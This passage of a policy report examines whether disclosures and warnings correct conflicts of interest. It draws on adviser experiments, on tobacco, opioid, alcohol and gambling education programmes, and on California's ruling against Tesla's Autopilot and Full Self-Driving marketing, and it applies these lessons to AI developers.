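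Across the coin, house and dot experiments, disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, a moderate effect. However, overlapping groups of researchers ran all three. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), a separate team, Deck and Tracy, used coin jars to study advisers with reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can worsen a conflict of interest but may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

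### Pressure to follow advice that people distrust

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 members of the public and gave half of them a choice between two dice lotteries for small prizes. In a pre-test, 98% of people had preferred lottery A. Most advisers won a prize only if the chooser picked B, and most of those advisers recommended B. When the adviser hid this interest, 53% of the choosers who were advised to pick B did so. When the adviser disclosed it, 81% did, although they trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice.

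Choosers said they felt uncomfortable refusing and wanted to help the adviser. Once both sides know what the adviser stands to gain, a disclosure can sound like a request for a favour. Raising the top prize from $20 to $50 didn't weaken the effect. In that experiment, 36% of choosers followed the bad advice without disclosure and 82% did so with disclosure.

Choosers followed bad advice much less often when the experimenters, rather than the adviser, told them about the conflict. In an experiment with 126 pairs, 92% of choosers followed bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict. This fell to 72% when the experimenters disclosed it with the adviser's knowledge, and to 47% when they did so without the adviser's knowledge.

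Privacy also made choosers less likely to follow bad advice. When choosers decided in front of an adviser who had disclosed a conflict, 88% took the bad advice, but only 50% stuck with it once the adviser had left and they could reconsider. Even among choosers who decided in private from the start, more followed bad advice after a disclosure (59%) than when the conflict stayed hidden (15%).

Much of this pressure should disappear when someone reads a company's notice alone at home, because refusing the advice offends nobody. These experiments are more relevant when a salesperson demonstrates an AI product or the developer's staff train a teacher. They are also a reason for someone other than the developer to explain the developer's interests.

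### When disclosure helps

Disclosure worked much better when advisers could avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein repeated the dot experiment with 101 new pairs and let advisers choose whether to be paid for accurate guesses or high ones. When their choice would stay secret, 63% chose the conflicted payment, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the average advice was 8 dots too high, compared with 62 under secrecy, and guessers earned more than twice as much. Of the advisers who turned down the conflict, 74% gave an ethical reason.

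Developers can't stop earning money from their products, but they can avoid some conflicts of interest. For example, a company could choose not to sell ads beside medical answers or tie its safety team's bonuses to sales. If it had to disclose such conflicts, it might accept fewer of them.

A second opinion can also help. Robertson found that disclosing a conflict improved people's guesses when an unbiased adviser was also available, though people were poor at judging when they needed one. In research by Loewenstein and colleagues, disclosure seemed to work only when people received both opinions at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. Someone who reads a developer's claims in March and an independent test in June doesn't meet the first condition.

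### Too much trust in silence

The advisers in these experiments could lie, whereas Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied senders who could only tell the truth or stay silent, as in the theory of unravelling. Each sender saw a number and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, so a receiver should have taken silence to mean a low number.

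Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many receivers guessed too high when they saw no number. Senders expected this and were right on average, so they had good reason to withhold low numbers.

Suppose, for example, that the numbers run from 1 to 5 and receivers guess 3 whenever a sender is silent. Unravelling then stops, because senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by saying nothing. The numbers they hide average 1.5, half of what receivers assume. Receivers can correct their guesses only if they find out afterwards what the silent senders were hiding.

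Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting without repeated feedback, which suggests that experience can teach scepticism. AI users rarely get comparable feedback. Someone who is not told how often a chatbot misreads lab results seldom finds out later, or learns whether the developer had a figure.

Making an adviser's silence obvious may be an easier remedy. In a third experiment by Sah and Loewenstein, with 248 advisers, some could choose whether to disclose how they were paid, and guessers received a notice if their adviser declined. Of these advisers, 23% accepted a conflict of interest, compared with 39% of those whose payment stayed secret and 16% of those who had to disclose it. A standard form that leaves a visible blank for each missing test result could put similar pressure on developers. Omissions are much harder to notice when the developer chooses the report's headings.

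### Warnings that make a seller more credible

People are more willing to believe a speaker who appears to be arguing against their own interest. In 1978, the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken had participants read a speech in which a political candidate supported environmental protection. Some participants had reason to expect the opposite, because the candidate had ties to business or was speaking to a pro-business audience. These participants considered the candidate less biased and agreed with the speech more than participants who had expected a pro-environment message.

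By the same reasoning, a developer that admits a weakness should be more believable than one that only praises its product. OpenAI's admission that GPT-4's safeguards were brittle is a plausible example. But a seller can also admit a fault to make the rest of its message more convincing.

*Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) tested whether a warning could eventually help sell a product. In the first study, 71 smokers saw an advertisement for an unfamiliar cigarette brand, with or without a health warning, and could order packs for $2 each. Some would receive them within a day and the rest in three months. In the second study, 74 women saw an advertisement for an artificial sweetener and could buy it immediately or two weeks later. The participants believed the purchases were real, but the researchers never supplied the products.

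| Average number ordered | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, delivery within a day | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Cigarettes, delivery in three months | 5.16 | 0.87 |
| Sweetener, bought immediately | 0.33 | 5.50 |
| Sweetener, bought two weeks later | 2.92 | 0.80 |

The warnings reduced immediate orders but increased delayed ones. Steinhart and colleagues argued that people think about distant things in general terms, so the specific side effects fade while the impression of an honest advertisement remains. In another of their studies, with 76 men and a hair-loss drug, a warning did not at first change how trustworthy the advertisement seemed. Two weeks later, men who had seen the warning rated its trustworthiness 4.88 out of 7, while those who had not rated it 3.35.

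The pattern is consistent, but the evidence is thin. Groups in the purchase studies averaged fewer than 20 people, and several results barely reached statistical significance. Order sizes also varied widely. Among smokers who saw the warning and expected delivery in three months, the standard deviation was 7.38 packs, larger than the average order, which suggests that a few big orders strongly influenced the results. The finding applies to warnings inside advertisements that also promise benefits, as in the launch announcement for a health chatbot, and may not apply to a standalone warning.

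Older research gives another reason to measure the effects of warnings after a delay. Hovland and Weiss (1951) attributed the same arguments to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. People were at first more likely to agree with a credible source, but four weeks later the source no longer mattered, according to a summary in Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*. Psychologists have since found this delayed increase in persuasion reliably only under certain conditions. Where it does occur, someone may remember a chatbot's answer after forgetting the notice beside it. Tests that question people immediately after a warning would miss both delayed effects. The side-effects researchers raised this problem in INSEAD Knowledge.

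### From the laboratory to the market

Experiments like these can identify mechanisms because the researchers know the true value of the jar and change one condition at a time. They can't show how large the effects would be for a real company, and none of the experiments above had an AI developer as the speaker. Participants played for small sums over a few rounds, with no journalists to investigate an adviser and no court to award damages.

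Researchers dispute whether those outside pressures would make disclosure work. Loewenstein and colleagues cited experiments in which disclosure worked better when people could punish biased advisers or received many rounds of feedback, but doubted that either was practical where bias is hard to identify. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) criticised the more favourable experiments for making it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. A developer's staff may sincerely believe an overly generous account of their own product, which makes the bias harder for users to notice and for courts to punish.

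Studies of drug company payments to doctors show that the effects of disclosure vary outside the laboratory too. According to the research review in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several types of drug, both branded and generic. A federal disclosure law in 2012 had little effect on average payments, but led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors.

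Repeated contact could also favour the company. Cain suggested that professional advisers have more opportunity and more incentive than their clients to learn from experience, including how to manipulate people better. A developer can compare versions of a message across millions of users, while each user sees only one.

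## What happened when tobacco, opioid, alcohol and gambling companies ran risk education

Tobacco, opioid, alcohol and gambling companies have all paid for education about the dangers of their own products. Their programmes show how companies behave when large sums are at stake, which experiments with jars of coins can't. But the evidence is mostly observational. Researchers rarely assigned audiences to a programme at random, so the results usually have other possible explanations.

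The companies also had more control over some programmes than others:

| Programme | Who paid | Who wrote the message |
|---|---|---|
| "Think. Don't Smoke" | Philip Morris | Philip Morris |
| "truth" | Tobacco companies, through a legal settlement | An independent foundation |
| Opioid training for doctors | Manufacturers, on a regulator's orders | Accredited educators, following the regulator's outline |
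| School lessons about alcohol | Drinks companies, through other organisations | Charities and an education company |
| "When the fun stops, stop" | Four betting companies | An advertising agency, for a body the companies had founded |

### Tobacco: two campaigns for the same teenagers

From 1998 to 2002, Philip Morris ran television advertisements in the United States under the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke". They featured young role models who explained why they didn't smoke, but neglected addiction and long-term health effects.

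A rival campaign, "truth", began in February 2000. Tobacco companies had settled lawsuits with 46 states in 1998 for $206 billion over 25 years, and some of the money went to a new charity, the American Legacy Foundation, which ran the campaign. The foundation's board included governors, state attorneys general and medical experts. *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002), a report for the foundation, described the campaign's themes as addiction, long-term illness and the companies' marketing to young people. In one advertisement, the foundation told viewers that the industry's product killed 1,200 people a day.

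A 2002 journal article by Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, also called *Getting to the truth*, compared telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds from before the "truth" campaign began and ten months into it. Teenagers who had seen "truth" held stronger anti-tobacco views. Those who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements generally didn't, and they were more open to smoking. Such surveys can't show whether teenagers saw the advertisements or formed their views first, because those already curious about smoking may pay more attention to advertisements about it.

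Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, reduced this problem by following 16,327 school students from 2000 to 2002. Non-smokers who often recalled seeing "truth" had 25% lower odds of taking up smoking than those who rarely did. Frequent recall of "Think. Don't Smoke" was associated with 76% higher odds of newly intending to smoke soon, but not with starting to smoke. Among students at low risk of smoking, it was also associated with slightly stronger anti-smoking beliefs.

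The researchers had planned a better test, in which randomly chosen communities would receive extra "truth" advertising. The extra advertising barely changed how many students noticed the campaign, so they compared what individual students remembered instead. The foundation also had an interest in the outcome, and its staff helped write all three of these studies of its campaign.

In *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising on youth smoking-related beliefs*, Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006) measured exposure using television ratings from 75 media markets, rather than students' memories, and compared it with survey answers from 103,172 students. Tobacco companies' advertisements for young people had little relation to whether students smoked or wanted to. Among students in grades 10 and 12, each additional viewing of an advertisement aimed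 at parents was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past month. Unmeasured differences between markets could explain an association of that size, so the evidence that the companies' advertisements did no good is stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

The two campaigns differed in content as well as in who controlled them, so teenagers may have responded to the message rather than its source. But the conflict of interest probably shaped the message, because Philip Morris had little reason to pay for advertisements attacking its own marketing. Tobacco money paid for both campaigns, and the important difference was who decided how to spend it.

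### What tobacco companies wanted from the programmes

Lawsuits in the 1990s made tobacco companies' internal documents public. After reviewing nearly 500 of them, Landman, Ling and Glantz concluded in *Tobacco industry youth smoking prevention programs* (2002) that the industry started its youth programmes in the 1980s to forestall legislation. In a 1991 document, Philip Morris said its youth programmes would be successful if they led to fewer laws "restricting or banning our sales and marketing activities" (UCSF, *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows*, 2002). The Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, had its lobbyists rate the programmes' value as a legislative tool. Landman, Ling and Glantz found no sign that any company had studied whether its programme reduced smoking.

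Even when tobacco companies did want to discourage teenagers from smoking, their goal differed from that of public health campaigns, which try to persuade people never to start. According to HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking*, the director of Philip Morris's youth programmes testified that the programmes aimed to delay smoking until age 18. A company can honestly oppose underage smoking and still want customers at 18, and a message that presents smoking as an adult choice serves both aims.

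*It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, a case study of Philip Morris's later efforts to help smokers quit, reports that earlier research had also identified defence in litigation as a purpose of the youth programmes. An AI developer can use its warnings to defend itself in the same way.

### Opioids: independent courses with unknown effects

The opioid programme had safeguards that the tobacco campaigns lacked. In 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required makers of long-acting opioid painkillers to offer voluntary training to prescribers. The manufacturers gave grants to accredited education organisations, which designed the courses around core messages from the FDA.

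Heyward, Olson and colleagues (2019) reviewed the programme in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using 9,739 pages of FDA records they obtained through a freedom of information request. The FDA wanted 60% of 320,000 prescribers to take a course by 2016, but only 88,316, or 27.6%, took one. The manufacturers partly blamed competing courses and confusion about which ones counted. After the second year they promised a publicity campaign, but they still hadn't run it by the fifth year.

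Audits found that the courses followed the FDA's outline closely. The main problem was that between 10% and 31% of the audited courses, depending on the year, failed to disclose their funding properly or to resolve financial conflicts of interest. A regulator's outline and outside authors may therefore prevent the most obvious omissions, although Heyward and colleagues did not assess the quality of the teaching.

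The manufacturers' evidence on what the programme achieved was much weaker:

| Question | What the manufacturers reported | Why this didn't answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did prescribers learn more? | In the third year, those who had taken a course scored 84.6%; others scored 79.7% | The survey had no scores from before the course, and in the next survey a third of the comparison group said they had taken one |
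| Did patients understand the risks? | Patients who replied knew the risks well | Only 3.5% replied in the fourth year, and they were better educated than typical patients |
| Did prescribing fall? | Long-acting opioid prescriptions fell by 6.9% | The decline began before the programme, and prescriptions for fast-acting opioids, which it didn't cover, fell by 15.6% |
| Did fewer people die? | Fatal overdoses fell in three states and in national insurance data | Nobody compared the patients of trained and untrained prescribers |

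The FDA asked for studies that would follow prescribers before and after training and compare them with prescribers who hadn't taken it. The manufacturers had not done these studies by 2017. One obstacle was that they had no list of who had completed the courses, according to Pink Sheet's *Opioid Continuing Education Rules Hamper REMS Assessments*. Keeping companies out of the training also made it harder for them to evaluate the results. An independent evaluator with access to both training and prescribing records could have avoided this problem.

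The FDA shared the blame. *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), a review by the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that the FDA took more than a year to respond to one annual assessment. That left manufacturers five weeks before the next was due, and they submitted much the same methods again. In 2018 the FDA changed the goal from reducing addiction, overdose and death to educating prescribers. The inspector general pointed out that education is measurable but doesn't necessarily reduce misuse. The review also found that deceptive marketing by some manufacturers had undermined the training.

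The FDA disputed the Heyward study, as FDAnews' *FDA Fires Back at Study Critiquing Opioid REMS Strategy* (2020) reported. One of the study's authors was an unpaid witness for Baltimore in its lawsuit against opioid manufacturers, and another co-founded a consultancy whose clients included plaintiffs in opioid cases. But the inspector general also found that the FDA couldn't tell whether the programme had reduced harm.

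Training did not guarantee safe prescribing even when it was compulsory. The FDA's stricter programme for fast-acting fentanyl required prescribers to train and enrol. The drug can stop the breathing of patients whose bodies aren't used to opioids, yet after five years between 35% and 55% of the patients receiving it were not used to them. *Assessment of the FDA risk evaluation and mitigation strategy*, a review of FDA documents, found no report that the programme had removed anyone for inappropriate prescribing. Scott Gottlieb, then head of the FDA, said there might be "a disconnect between prescriber knowledge and prescriber behavior".

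The stricter programme may still have helped. In Medicare data, *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* found a temporary fall in fentanyl prescribing after the programme began and a lasting fall in the share of prescriptions going to patients with no known opioid tolerance. These changes can't be credited to education alone, because the programme also restricted who could prescribe and dispense the drugs.

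### Alcohol: disputed websites and lessons on peer pressure

Alcohol companies fund organisations that inform the public about drinking. *How alcohol industry organisations mislead the public about alcohol and cancer* (Petticrew, Maani Hessari and colleagues, 2018) analysed what 27 industry-related organisations told people about cancer. Some denied or left out the link between drinking and cancer. Others mentioned it but misrepresented the risk, or shifted attention away from alcohol's own effect on common cancers.

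One of the organisations, the British charity Drinkaware, objected. Larsen, Wallace and colleagues (2018), whose lead author worked for Drinkaware, wrote in *Accuracy of alcohol and breast cancer risk information on Drinkaware's website* that the analysis had ignored much of the charity's information and how prominently it presented the risks. In *Reply to Comment on Maani Hessari*, Petticrew's team rejected the criticism and pointed to further misleading information from the charity. Part of the disagreement is about method. A website can state a risk correctly on one page and obscure it on another, so researchers have to judge what an ordinary reader would take away. The original study did not measure what readers believed.

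van Schalkwyk, Petticrew and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the curriculum*, examined school materials from Drinkaware and two other providers with industry funding. The lessons blamed underage drinking mainly on peer pressure and poor choices. They made little or no mention of alcohol marketing, and didn't discuss how price and availability affect drinking. They also presented alcohol as a normal adult product that children should learn to use responsibly when older.

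The drinks company Diageo has sponsored one programme, Smashed, a play with accompanying lessons, since 2005. The programme's website did not disclose who funded it. A Diageo executive set a goal of reaching more than five million people by 2025. Another provider, the Alcohol Education Trust, estimated that over 700,000 children had used its materials, assuming that one year group in each school had done so. Neither figure measures whether anyone drank less. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues examined what the lessons contained but didn't test their effect on pupils either.

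### Gambling: a slogan and a pop-up

In 2014, the British betting companies William Hill, Ladbrokes, Coral and Paddy Power founded the Senet Group in response to public concern about gambling advertising. Its board had two members from the industry, two from outside it and an independent chair. In 2015, the group began its main educational work, a campaign with the slogan "When the fun stops, stop". According to *When the Fun Stops, Stop*, a study of the campaign's origins and content, the advertising agency that created the campaign also worked for gambling companies. The Senet Group was voluntary, but Britain has since introduced a compulsory levy on gambling companies.

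The slogan covers when to stop gambling, but not the odds or how games encourage people to keep playing. People with a gambling problem are also the least able to follow it, since they may find it hard to stop whether or not they are still having fun.

According to *Designing Improved Safer Gambling Messages for Race and Sports Betting*, research on similar messages suggests that gamblers largely ignore generic slogans, particularly on signs inside venues. Some messages can backfire if they reach the wrong audience.

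More specific messages may work better at the moment of decision. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* used records of 1.6 million sessions by about 70,000 online gamblers. A simple pop-up led 0.67% of highly involved gamblers to stop playing immediately. One that also compared their play with other people's and corrected common misconceptions led 1.39% to stop.

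The improvement was about seven gamblers in every thousand, and the two groups contained different people, so it wasn't a true experiment. Stopping once is also a modest gain, because a gambler can start another session later. Still, the researchers measured what people did after seeing the warning, which the opioid manufacturers failed to do in five years.

### Making the customer responsible

In all four industries, at least some of the material attributed harm mainly to customers' choices. The tobacco programmes told teenagers to refuse cigarettes, the alcohol lessons taught them to resist peer pressure, and the gambling slogan told players to stop. The opioid training focused on prescribers and patients, although the manufacturers' marketing contributed to the problem. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues cite similar school programmes from food, plastics and firearms companies.

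Alcohol companies have used the same argument against regulation. In submissions about Ireland's health warnings, they attributed the harm from alcohol to a small number of "problem drinkers", according to *Labelling the debate*. The World Health Organization has warned against such wording because drinking can cause cancer even at levels not considered abuse.

Telling people to take care is often good advice, but it becomes misleading when it leaves out causes that the company controls, such as the product's design, price or advertising. Leaving these out also affects which remedies people consider. If children's drinking is blamed only on their friends, the remedy seems to be more lessons, whereas a government might restrict advertising if it were recognised as part of the cause. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports, from an internal planning document,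 that tobacco companies knew in the 1980s that their voluntary agreements didn't work but promoted them partly to prevent compulsory rules.

AI developers also assign responsibility to users in their terms of use. Users can prevent some harm by checking answers, but developers choose a chatbot's confident tone, its tendency to agree with people and how they advertise it. A fair account of over-reliance, which means trusting a system when it is wrong or unable to do a task, would include those choices. The courses that AI companies now fund can be judged by whether they cover them.

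### How far the comparison applies to AI

Tobacco is the weakest of the four comparisons with AI. Cigarettes harm people when used as intended, so a successful prevention campaign loses the company customers. AI systems have large benefits, and most uses don't injure anyone. A developer can also gain from teaching users about its product's weaknesses, because a programmer who learns to test a chatbot's code may get more from the product and keep paying for it.

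Opioids are a closer comparison to AI, because they help suitable patients and their danger depends heavily on who takes them and how. Manufacturers earned money from unsuitable prescriptions as well as suitable ones. A chatbot subscription likewise costs the same whether someone asks for a recipe or for advice about chest pain. The conflict of interest is therefore greatest where an effective warning would send people elsewhere, and smallest where it would help them use the product better.

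The claim that harm does not come from normal use also needs evidence. Alcohol companies make the same claim, and it is wrong for cancer. It is far more plausible for AI, but developers would have to measure how often ordinary use leads to harm rather than assume that only careless users are harmed.

Some AI developers have been more open than tobacco companies were. OpenAI admitted the weakness of GPT-4's safeguards when it released the model, whereas tobacco companies knew that their products were addictive and caused cancer long before they admitted it. Outsiders should still be cautious about judging intentions from public conduct. The tobacco programmes also looked responsible, and researchers learned what the companies wanted from them only after lawsuits exposed internal records.

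The choice of industries also makes the comparison look worse for AI. Researchers study company-funded education mostly where they already suspect a problem, and several of those who examined tobacco and alcohol programmes want companies kept out of risk education. These four industries are useful for understanding how such education can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

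AI developers have one advantage over the opioid manufacturers, who couldn't see which prescribers had taken their courses. A developer can randomly vary a warning among its users and record whether they check an answer or stop asking questions. It could publish the results or let outside researchers run the test.

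## The Autopilot record: marketing, driver beliefs and rulings against Tesla

Tesla, the American electric carmaker, has sold AI driving software under the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Both are driver assistance software, which steers, brakes or accelerates while a human must keep watching and stay responsible. Tesla suggested in its promotion that the software could do much more, but told drivers in its manuals and on-screen notices to stay alert. A regulator, buyers and crash victims have brought cases over what Tesla told people, so judges and jurors have had to consider how far a warning can correct the impression an advertisement gives.

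| Case | Main question | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| California regulator | Did Tesla's product names and website mislead the public? | The regulator found that they did; Tesla has sued to overturn the finding |
| Buyers' class action | Did Tesla misdescribe what buyers paid for? | No ruling on the claims; an appeals court has stopped buyers suing as a group for now |
| Benavides | Did Autopilot's design or warnings contribute to a death? | A jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault; Tesla has appealed |
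| South Korean complaint | Did Tesla sell software that most buyers could not legally use? | The regulator is investigating |

Of these four, only Benavides required a decision about what caused a crash.

### What Tesla promised and what it warned

In October 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that every car leaving the factory had the hardware for "Level 5 Autonomy". On the 0-to-5 scale engineers use to grade driving automation, a Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere, while a Level 2 system, such as Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, only assists a human driver. Tesla kept a version of the hardware claim on its website's Autopilot page until August 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025). Tesla also promised safety "substantially greater than that of a human driver".

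Musk said at the same event that he felt "pretty good" about demonstrating a drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 "without the need for a single touch". When the court issued its order in August 2025, Tesla did not dispute that its cars still couldn't do this.

Fortune (2021) reported that by 2021 Tesla was charging $10,000 for Full Self-Driving, and that Musk expected its cars to drive themselves more safely than humans that year. Tesla's website described a system designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The site said owners would only have to get in and name a destination. If they said nothing, the car would check their calendar for one, then drop them at the entrance and park itself. The *Accusation* (2022) filed by the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the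 state, quotes these passages.

Tesla also published a disclaimer on the website saying that the "currently enabled features require active driver supervision" and that the car was not autonomous. Tesla instructed drivers to use Autopilot only on divided, limited-access highways without stop signs or crossing traffic, according to a post from Marquette University Law School. Quimbee, a publisher of legal case summaries, notes that when drivers switched Autopilot on, Tesla displayed prompts to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.

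The promotion and the disclaimer can both be literally true, because Tesla could describe what the car would do one day and add that a human had to supervise it for now. But the words "currently enabled" also imply that supervision is temporary. In a video of a car driving itself, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Someone who believed this could read the disclaimer as a formality rather than a warning that the software might fail.

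Tesla had a direct financial interest in the more optimistic reading. In early 2017, Thomas LoSavio, who later led the buyers' lawsuit, paid $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and $3,000 for Full Self-Driving. Much of the value of Full Self-Driving lay in what Tesla said the car would eventually do. On a 2024 earnings call, Musk said that Tesla would have to replace the computers of Full Self-Driving buyers whose cars had earlier-generation hardware, and that he was "kind of glad" that not many people had bought the package.

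### What drivers believed

Many people overestimated what cars could do. In 2018, the safety organisations Thatcham Research and Euro NCAP commissioned a survey in which more than half of British drivers believed they could already buy a car that drives itself. A third of respondents worldwide said they would be tempted to text while using assisted driving, and one in ten believed they could have a quick nap, according to the British consumer organisation Which? (2019).

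The survey shows that the misunderstanding was common, but not that Tesla caused it. The question about buying a self-driving car was not only about Tesla, and journalists and other carmakers had been promising driverless cars for years. People who feel tempted to text also may not do it. To measure the effect of a name, researchers would need to describe the same system under different names and compare people's answers. They would also need to question people who had read a warning to measure its effect.

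After studying an early fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates accidents, concluded that over-reliance on Autopilot and a lack of understanding of it could be deadly. The Center for Auto Safety (2018), a consumer group campaigning for a ruling against Tesla, cited that conclusion in a letter asking the California DMV to act against the company's marketing. The group said Tesla's promotion and Musk's public statements had made it reasonable for owners to believe that the car could drive itself.

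Drivers may also come to rely too much on the software through experience. Someone who knows the rules can still stop watching the road, because the warning comes to seem unnecessary after the car has handled the same commute a hundred times without trouble. Neither the California judge's finding about names nor a longer manual would solve that problem.

Tesla recalled Autopilot in 2023 over fears that drivers were over-relying on it, according to *Tesla under threat of California sales ban over Autopilot naming*. Over-reliance can be treated as a problem with the vehicle, as in a recall, or with what the company told buyers, as in an advertising case. Both explanations can apply to the same driver, who may have bought the car with inflated expectations and then found them confirmed on most journeys.

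The judge in the California case had evidence that concerned Tesla more directly. According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, she considered surveys in which people saw Tesla's marketing claims and then said whether they thought a Tesla could drive itself. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, is sharply critical of Tesla's marketing, but it quotes the judge's reasoning at length.

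### How the California case developed

The DMV began looking into Tesla's marketing in May 2021. State rules forbid companies to advertise a vehicle as autonomous if it doesn't meet the legal definition. In July 2022 the DMV filed its accusation, which covered statements it had found on Tesla's website on five dates over the previous 14 months. It argued that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were themselves claims that the cars would operate autonomously. It also argued that Tesla's disclaimer contradicted those claims and therefore "does not cure the violation".

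Tesla replied in 2023 that it had relied on the DMV's "implicit approval", since the agency had not objected to the names earlier. It also argued that California's rules restricted truthful speech protected by the US Constitution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). The complaint about delay had some basis, since by Tesla's account the DMV had known about the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving since 2016. But the DMV's delay does not show that drivers understood the names correctly.

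In June 2024, Tesla asked Juliet Cox, an administrative law judge, to dismiss the case. Its lawyers pointed to many disclosures that drivers must supervise the features. They also argued that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates. Cox refused to dismiss the case before the DMV could introduce its evidence, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).

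At a five-day hearing held by Cox in July 2025, Tesla lawyer Matthew Benedetto said that cars with Full Self-Driving capabilities could not yet drive themselves, according to Webull. The two sides therefore agreed about what the cars could do but disagreed about what Tesla had led people to believe.

In November 2025, Cox proposed a decision that treated the two names differently. She found "Autopilot" misleading but not unambiguously false. Tesla had long compared the feature to an aeroplane's autopilot, which still needs a pilot, but Cox found that a reasonable person could think a car on Autopilot didn't need the driver's constant attention. She placed the name in "a long but unlawful tradition" of companies using ambiguity to mislead consumers while keeping some deniability.

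Cox called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally. That argument is hard to reconcile with charging thousands of dollars for a product whose name described its main attraction. Bryant Walker Smith defends the literal reading in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, and describes that reading as a foundation for several legal proceedings around the world.

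Tesla also said that the line about "no action required" described its intentions for the future. Cox rejected this argument because Tesla had written the line in the present tense.

### Whether the disclaimers prevented deception

Tesla's disclaimers deserve some weight. A prompt to hold the wheel at the start of every journey gives drivers a specific instruction when they can use it. Tesla also put a supervision notice on its website, where people could read it before buying.

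A disclaimer works best when it narrows an otherwise accurate claim, for example by telling drivers that lane-keeping works only on certain roads. When it contradicts the main claim, buyers must guess which of the two statements the company means. Price, design and the chief executive's speeches may encourage them to believe the main claim. Tesla had relied on its disclosures since at least 2024, but Cox still found the names misleading.

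After the ruling, Tesla wrote on X that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". But Cox had already written that the DMV could act to prevent deception and didn't need evidence that any particular advertisement had deceived or harmed anyone, according to *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules*.

Her finding is therefore about what the marketing was likely to convey, and can't be used to estimate how many drivers it deceived. The lack of complaints can't be used for that either, because someone who wrongly trusts a car and never crashes may not discover the mistake, and someone who paid for a future feature may keep waiting for it instead of complaining.

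The same reasoning should make readers cautious about Microsoft's former warning, "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice", because Microsoft also promoted the chatbot for health questions. Cox's decision sets no standard for chatbots, since California's rules on advertising autonomous vehicles don't apply to them. But it is an example of a judge assessing a company's promotion and disclaimers together, rather than accepting the most cautious sentence as the company's real message.

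### A small penalty and a change of name

Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. Without that threat, she wrote, Tesla "offers no reason for the DMV to expect" that it would change the name Autopilot. She decided against restitution because the case had not established how much buyers had lost and calculating the amount would be impractical.

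On 16 December 2025, the DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalties. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and said it would suspend Tesla's dealer licence for 30 days if the company did not address its use of the name Autopilot within 60 days. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) notes that Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

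On 17 February 2026 the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had complied by no longer using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and would keep its licences. Tesla had gone further in January by discontinuing Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. It also replaced the $8,000 one-time price of Full Self-Driving with a subscription of $99 a month. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* pointed out that these changes also steered customers towards the paid product.

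The case took almost five years from the first review to the name change, and Tesla sold cars in California throughout. It ended with no suspension and no refunds. A company considering misleading promotion could conclude that the worst outcome was having to stop it. But the threat of suspension seems to have worked once it was credible, since California is Tesla's largest American market and has a factory that builds about half a million of its cars a year.

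Tesla sued to overturn the finding four days before the DMV announced that the company had complied. It told the Los Angeles County Superior Court that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla's two main arguments, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, are that the DMV presented no evidence of actual confusion and that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing the warnings. Cox had concluded that the law requires no evidence of actual confusion, so the court may have to decide whether she was right, which it could do without learning anything new about what drivers believed.

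### Why buyers struggle to sue together

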